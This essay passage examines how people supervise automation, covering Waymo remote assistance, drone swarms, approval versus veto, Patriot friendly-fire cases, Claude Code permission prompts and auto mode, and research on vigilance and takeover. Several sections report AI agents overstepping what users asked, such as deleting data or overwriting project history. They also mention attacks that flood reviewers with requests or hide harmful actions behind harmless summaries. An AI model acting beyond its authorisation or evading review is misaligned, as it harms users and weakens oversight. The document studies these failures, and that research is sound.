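With only 70 agents, the second fleet would send 600 requests a minute while the agents cleared 140, so the backlog would grow by 460 a minute. After 5 minutes, every car would have asked once. About 700 would have reached an agent, and 2,300 would still be in the queue. The last of them would wait more than 16 minutes. Because a waiting car does not ask again, the queue would then stay at roughly that length, with about three quarters of the fleet waiting at any moment.

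The argument over how often people intervene cannot be settled from published staff numbers. Waymo's cars provide about 400,000 rides a week, or 40 a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, the 70 agents could answer up to 3.5 requests per ride, or one every 2.8 miles. The true number may be far lower, since agents also handle collisions and talk to the police, and a company needs spare staff for busy periods.

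A shared pool of agents handles irregular requests much better than agents assigned to fixed groups of cars. Suppose requests arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and agents are busy 80% of the time. If each agent serves only a fixed group of 43 cars, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of up to 2 minutes. If all 70 agents share one queue, the average wait is well under a second, because when one agent is busy another is almost always free. The benefit depends on the cars having unrelated problems, because an event that stops hundreds of cars makes all the agents busy at once.

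### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars follow the normal rule that every driver has to stop at a dark signal, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

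The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports these figures from it:

- More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of them.
- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the fire at the substation.

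Waymo apologised and told the hearing that the surge of requests had slowed both its agents' responses and its telephone line for first responders. In one case it took almost an hour to respond to the city.

In the earlier illustration, if 1,500 cars ask for help at the same moment and 70 agents clear 140 requests a minute, the last car waits about 11 minutes for an answer. If an agent needs 3 minutes to understand each chaotic junction, the last car waits more than an hour. The number of agents available that day is unknown, because Waymo published its figure of 70 two months later and that figure covers every city it serves.

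Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have given them all in 50 minutes, which would have been light work spread over an afternoon and evening. The trouble came from many requests arriving together, individual requests taking longer than 30 seconds, or both.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests another cause, though he notes that this is speculation. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow well beyond what a shortage of agents would produce. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing a car in the middle of such a jam achieves nothing until someone frees the car in front, so the order of the answers matters as well as the number. A queue that treats each car as a separate case doesn't account for that order. Smith also argues that a car that merely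 pauses in a live traffic lane has not reached a safe state, and that it arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4.

During the blackout, neglect time in the fan-out formula fell because a car that normally drove for many minutes without help met a doubtful junction every few blocks. Interaction time probably rose because the scenes were harder to interpret. A fleet with ample staff on an ordinary day can therefore become badly understaffed within minutes.

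Waymo's main remedy was to lengthen neglect time. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had caused no difficulty in smaller outages. It now gives the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had set up a way to rank problems by urgency. Fewer requests shorten the queues, but people then check fewer of the cars' decisions. The company declined to tell the city how many vehicles it has for each remote operator, or when it would be able to respond faster.

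### One commander and a hundred robots

A person can serve far more machines by giving one instruction to many at once. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme at Army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's "swarm commander" during the final field exercise. The swarm had more than 100 robots, most of which were small drones and the rest ground vehicles.

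Adams described the work in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?* The commander wore a virtual reality headset, started a mission plan that the team had prepared, and then called "plays", like a quarterback in American football. Each play was a ready-made task for a group of robots, and the commander adjusted it to the situation before issuing it. The robots drove and flew themselves. The commander also watched for trouble, including robots that had lost contact among the buildings.

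The researchers estimated the commander's workload from body sensor data, combining five components of workload, and also asked the commander to rate it. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, typically for 3 to 5 minutes at a time and during stressful events, such as 29 mph gusts that the team had never flown in before. The commander still completed the missions and said afterwards that carrying on had never felt impossible.

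The workload rose while the commander was adjusting a play and dropped sharply once the robots received it. Starting the mission plan hardly changed the workload, since it took only a button press. The simple fan-out formula therefore fits a swarm badly. If adjusting a play takes 2 minutes and the play directs 20 robots, the commander spends 6 seconds per robot.

The other half of the explanation is neglect time. A small drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes, but the missions ran for around three hours, so 100 drones would have needed about five battery changes a minute. The team wrote software that let a drone with a low battery request a replacement and fly back by itself. Without it, managing battery changes could have taken all of the commander's time. Adams expects the number of robots per person to keep growing as robots become able to recover from more problems by themselves.

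The experiment shows that the arrangement is possible, but it is weaker evidence that it would work routinely. The commander was trained and used a system that their own team had spent five years developing, in military airspace with no members of the public below. A swarm can also tolerate failures that a taxi service cannot. If three drones out of 100 stop working, the others can finish the mission, but three stopped robotaxis can delay an ambulance.

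The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on how much judgement each task requires. In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised five robots on a mock lunar search for minerals. The team completed 82.3% of its tasks even though one robot failed entirely. The operator's workload was already 78.2% on the project's own measure with only five robots. Such missions take more attention per robot because someone often has to check and interpret the scientific results.

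Descriptions of a system as run by "one person" can also omit many of the staff involved. Another OFFSET team, which described its system in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan but did not command the robots directly. A swarm operator reported to the commander and recommended tactics, an engineer looked after the health of the swarm, and a field operations officer led the support staff.

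## Approving and vetoing what a machine proposes

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a machine at level 5 waits for a person's approval, while one at level 6 acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At both levels the machine chooses the action, and the person only accepts or refuses it.

Requiring a person's approval and giving them a veto lead to the same result if the person answers every request promptly and correctly, but the results differ when the person is late, overloaded or absent.

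### What happens when nobody answers

| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | No action goes ahead, good or bad | Every action goes ahead, good or bad |
| The answer comes late | The action is late | The action has already happened |
| Too many requests arrive at once | A queue builds up | Some actions go ahead unchecked |

Suppose six requests arrive together and each takes 20 seconds to check. With a veto period of 60 seconds, the person checks three of them and the other three go ahead unread. If each request must wait for approval instead, the person can check all six, but the last one is delayed by two minutes. For the person to check every request before it goes ahead, the veto period must be at least the checking time multiplied by the number of requests that can arrive together, which is two minutes in this case.

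Which default is better depends on what silence costs. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and *D* the cost of holding up a right one. If nobody answers, approval is the better default when

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

A software agent might be wrong 1% of the time, and waiting for its user when it is right might cost £10. If it proposes to delete a database worth £10,000 and the user doesn't respond, the expected loss is £100 under a veto and £9.90 under approval. If it proposes to edit a file that the user can restore for £10, the expected loss is 10 pence under a veto and still £9.90 under approval. The agent should therefore wait for approval before the deletion but make the edit unless the user vetoes it.

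When Waymo's cars waited for approval at dark junctions in San Francisco, *D* was high because a stationary car can block an ambulance. In air defence, a battery that holds its fire may be destroyed along with its crew, and one that fires may kill a friendly aircrew.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for intercepting missiles and aircraft. Its computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and shows the crew a symbol for each. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

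The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile.

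This was formally approval, since the crew fired the missile themselves, but in practice it was closer to a veto. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so firing was the expected response and a crew needed a reason not to fire. The Defense Science Board's (2005) report on Patriot's performance in the war called the operating protocol "largely automatic".

A minute gave the crew time to read the symbol, but they had very little to check it against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. One of the two sets of codes that could have identified the aircraft had not been loaded. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very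 broad, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped mainly by bringing new information. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

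About a week and a half later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) reports that American batteries made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

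The system looks far more reliable when its mistakes are counted per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two fatal mistakes amount to roughly one in 20,000. But there were only nine real missiles, so even a very rare error made up a large share of the targets. A crew that thinks about the error rate per flight will trust the symbol on the screen, but once the symbol has appeared, the share of targets that are errors is more relevant.

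The crews could not have known the 18% figure in advance. But earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, and Hawley found that the operators' training never covered this. Automation had gradually turned the operators into supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills. Hawley argues that soldiers supervise effectively only if they make the final decision themselves rather than uncritically accept the computer's recommendation.

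The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. It still saw some merit in the automatic protocol. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Defending against a heavy missile attack would require the speed of automatic operation, but in this war friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

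### One dangerous command among many

A Patriot crew may face one such decision in a war, while a developer using an AI coding agent can face hundreds in a day because many agents require approval before they run a command or change a file.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic then began switching most individual and small-team users to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

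Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The automated check judged the same commands. Anthropic published enough figures to work out the whole comparison between the testers and the check.

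| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers also caught few of the commands that the check missed, refusing six of 116, or about 5%. Blocking every command that either the tester or the check objected to would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone.

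Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably made them less careful, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, when they had little reason to be tired of the requests.

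There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to all developers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous, and a tester who suspected this had little reason to refuse. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers let it run longer.

The comparison leaves out false alarms too. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but would have been unusable. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article from Anthropic, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, so indiscriminate blocking does not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The gap is strong evidence that a permission request alone protects people badly, but it tells us little about how developers would behave when guarding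 their own company's database.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting data from a live database. However, users chose their own modes, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

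### When people refuse more often

An independent experiment found people much better at refusing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, payments and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for another group, and the third group set rules in advance. The rules could allow, forbid or require the agent to ask first about four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

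The group with rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Its members set 140 rules, four each, so there were 35 people. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions and let 148 through. The group that approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more than the group with rules, which works out to roughly 60%. The automated review blocked 14.5 points more than the group with rules, or roughly 54%.

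The rules failed because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The rules reduced requests per person from 18 to about 11, but fewer interruptions did not by themselves lead to more careful answers.

Several differences could explain why people blocked about 60% of the bad actions in Yan's experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, which described everyday consequences instead of showing computer commands. They had also practised on examples. Perhaps most importantly, more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants were often reminded that the agent could be wrong. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work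 with a coding agent.

Developers' own accounts fall between the two results. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they checked more closely when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

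Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving the command without checking it.

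Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests without close review.

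### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless and useful. But the tester experiment suggests that many of the approvals are automatic.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work. People also reject plans because they want a different approach or an added requirement, so this rate does not measure how many plans they find dangerous. It does show that they use the decision to steer the agent, which they rarely do with single commands.

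A plan is easier to judge than a command because it deals with things the user knows about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and how to approach it, but only about 20% of those about carrying it out, such as which files to change or which commands to run. When people are asked to approve a command, they are judging a part of the work that they have mostly handed over.

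There are also far fewer plans than actions to review. A typical session has about four instructions from the user, and each leads to around ten actions by the agent. A developer could read one plan carefully in the time it takes to glance at 40 commands. However, approving a plan doesn't prevent the agent from departing from it or carrying out a sensible step in a destructive way.

### From approving to interrupting

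Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any approval. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Someone who approves every step can refuse the next one, so they seldom need to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run can stop it only by interrupting.

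This replaces approval with something like a veto, but with no set period for objecting. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who steps away briefly can miss all of it. The longest turns run for more than 45 minutes, which leaves more time to interrupt but requires someone to keep checking.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Most interruptions seem to be about the direction of the work rather than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run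 a risky command.

The agent can also stop by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is better than a yes-or-no question. However, like a robotaxi, it can ask only about problems it notices.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the independent surveys support it for routine actions. Being able to interrupt an agent is of very little use, however, when an action takes a second and cannot be undone.

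### Keeping people on the high-stakes actions

Reviewing only the serious actions would take much less time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for eight approvals. At two minutes each, a person would spend 16 minutes reviewing those eight, compared with about 33 hours for all 1,000.

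Automated checks still miss enough to make human approval worthwhile. In the earlier engineering tests, the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the user had been asked to approve the action, the model would not have had to guess what they meant.

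Anthropic therefore wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It repeated the advice in August, when it made auto mode the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers, describes some who already keep human review for certain actions. An engineer at the payroll firm Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent can change live systems. At Garner Health, an engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

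In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

The reviewer also needs to be able to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Showing the change may help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to let through four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands.

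A person may also need options besides approving or vetoing an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent platform lets a developer choose whether a person simply confirms an action or is handed control of it to change its details or add context first. The paper also warns of attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

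When people review only the actions that software flags as dangerous, a dangerous action mislabeled as routine never reaches them. Blocking certain actions outright stops some of these, and it doesn't depend on correct labels or on anyone's attention. Engineers at Nuro, for example, let auto mode handle routine coding but block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it.

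## What watching does to attention and skill

People who approve a machine's actions have to answer each request, but those who only monitor it may have nothing to do for hours and then have to take over within seconds. People who watch automation instead of doing the task themselves can lose awareness and skill. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It has several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

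### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants that a computer normally runs and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones, such as handling abnormal conditions. Those hard tasks require more skill than ordinary running. Operators used to maintain that skill by running the plant every day, but the computer now does this, so they lose practice.

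Checking the computer's decisions is similarly difficult. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement of the results would be.

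A sudden takeover also leaves no time to prepare. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act first and work out what the process is doing later.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. This need may go unnoticed at first, because the first people to monitor a new system ran the old one by hand and still have the skills, which their successors never learned. The paper reports few measurements, but laboratory researchers have tested most parts of its argument.

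### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second, and the participants reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements.

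People missed more skips after the first half hour of a two-hour session and did no better for the rest of it. Accuracy fell by about 10%, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams. A 30-minute break restored performance completely.

Missed signals can have two causes. Observers may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or they may become less willing to report one. In many later experiments, the chapter reports, only the willingness changed. This can be a reasonable response to rare signals. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a share *p* of movements are skips, the observer makes the fewest mistakes by reporting a skip only when

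evidence ratio > (1 − p) / p,

where the evidence ratio is how much more likely the observed movement would be if it were a skip than if it were an ordinary step.

Suppose an observer starts by expecting one skip in 10 movements and gradually learns that the true rate is one in 100. The table shows the effect over 20 minutes, assuming the average skip looks three standard deviations larger than the average step.

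| | Expects 1 in 10 | Expects 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence ratio needed | 9 | 99 |
| Skips reported, out of 12 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| False alarms | 15 | 1.4 |

The observer's eyesight is the same in both columns. The change cuts total mistakes by more than half but doubles missed skips, which is a bad trade if a skip represents a submarine or a failing pump.

Changing expectations are probably not the whole explanation. Mackworth warned one group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone. By the reasoning above, the warning should have led them to report more skips, but it had no effect. A telephone message urging another group to try harder produced a sharp improvement.

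### Complacency

Complacency, in this research, means checking automation too little because it seems to be working. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues measured it in two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes a 24-person version in detail.

The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. There were 16 faults every 10 minutes. When the computer missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key. For one group, the computer detected the same number of faults in every 10-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the other, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

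People in the second group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while detection in the first group remained low. In the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. When the computer stopped detecting faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but still caught fewer than the second.

The result depended on whether the computer's reliability changed, not on how few faults people had to catch. Within the first group, people with the worse computer had seven faults to catch in every 10 minutes instead of two, but they did not catch a significantly different share. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when automation's reliability doesn't change, people form an opinion of it early and stop revising that opinion.

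The word "complacency" may be unfair to the participants. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and another set of people, who had only the gauges to watch, detected faults very well. People with too much to do have to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect a computer that seems steady. But both groups in the main comparison had the same instructions and workload, so those cannot explain the difference between them.

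*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice does not remove it. The falling rate of refusals in Anthropic's coding sessions may be a related effect.

The same review covers automation bias, in which people follow a faulty recommendation or fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. This can happen to someone who is paying full attention. Engineers at Ohio State University led a study of 450 participants in which inaccurate AI predictions resulted in bad decisions about patients. The researchers' article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that nurses working alone easily handled routine cases that were difficult for the algorithm. When they saw its misleading predictions for those cases,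 they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The researchers found no sign that the nurses had stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. A person monitoring a system can see every reading on a screen and still not understand the readings or foresee what will follow.

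In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system at five levels of automation, from none to full. When the system failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide on their own than people who had been working manually. The system's users had noticed the relevant facts but understood them less well. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less understanding, which suggests that passive watching was the main cause.

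A control loop can also hide a fault from the person watching it. Suppose someone leaves a window open in a room with a thermostat. The heater runs for longer and the temperature stays at 20 degrees, so a person watching the thermometer sees nothing wrong. On a colder night the heater reaches its maximum output, and the temperature falls quickly. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage failures until it is too late to control them. The automation should therefore also show how much output it is using to keep the reading steady.

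*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 flight over the Pacific in which the autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine and the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

### Fading skill

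Even someone who understands the situation may no longer be able to control it. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. According to Bainbridge, operators who stop practising lose the finer points first, especially how strongly to correct and when. The strength of correction is the *K* in the steering equation for remote vehicles, and an out-of-practice operator can cause the same kind of growing swings even without a signal delay. The operator must then work out whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

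Airline pilots are the obvious group to test because autopilots do most of their flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), removing the automation in stages. The pilots' hand flying and instrument reading were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

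Bainbridge's argument therefore holds better for the pilots' mental skills than for their manual skills. The study compares pilots at a single point in time, so it cannot show how fast anyone's skill declined. All of the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and pilots with less manual experience might do worse.

### Better on ordinary days, worse after failures

If automation improves ordinary work but makes failures harder to handle, designers have to weigh the benefit against the harm. Endsley and Kaber looked for this trade-off in an experiment with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

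The experiment used ten levels of automation, which differ from Sheridan and Verplank's. Each level assigns four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) to the person, the computer or both. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times without warning, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked the student what was going on. The table shows Kaber and Endsley's results for selected levels.

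| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both | Among the most boxes handled |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Among the most boxes handled, but poor recovery from failures |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
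| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Good understanding, but poor recovery from failures |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Good understanding |

The trade-off is clearest at Level 3, where the students queued boxes for the computer to process. This was very productive, but the students were thinking about later boxes when the automation failed, so they reacted slowly and then handled fewer boxes by hand. Endsley and Kaber conclude in their fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), that people benefit most when automation carries out decisions, but only while the automation works.

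Students, however, knew more about their priorities and progress when the computer selected the targets or helped select them, probably because they had more time to look. Automation therefore does not always reduce awareness, but good awareness did not guarantee a quick recovery at level 8. The trials were very short, so they measured readiness after a few minutes of automation and did not measure how skills fade over years.

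Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after failures got worse. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

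Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simplified tasks applied to real control rooms. They tested licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that they did not find the expected trade-off. Trained operators work in crews, know their plant well and have procedures for failures, any of which might protect them.

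Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used and how it assessed awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. They also thought the study might have had too few operators to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons not to conclude that nuclear operators are immune to the effect, but neither these objections nor the 18 experiments can establish whether it is as large in a control room as among students.

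More automation can be safer even if the lumberjack effect is strong. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator prevents harm in 90% of failures, so harm occurs once in 10,000 hours. If engineers improve the system so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, but the operator becomes so detached that they prevent harm in only 50% of failures, harm occurs once in 20,000 hours. The system is then twice as safe, though a designer who assumed the operator would stay as alert as before would have expected it to be ten times as safe.

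### Taking back the wheel

Drivers face this problem without a professional operator's training, whether they are supervising a level 2 car or taking over from a level 3 one.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The overall average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or other device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when warned by sound or vibration rather than only visually, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

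At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. In everyday driving, people would probably take longer than that to respond, because people in an experiment expect something to happen. The 2.7 seconds also covers only the time until drivers start manual control. In a simulator study that Merat led in 2014, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley's review of Bainbridge's argument 40 years later, cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Endsley thinks both can be true, since drivers have more time to look around but may not use it. Drivers who don't notice when their awareness is low have no reason to pay more attention.

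The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how several of these weaknesses can combine. An Uber test car with one safety operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, about twice the average takeover time. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

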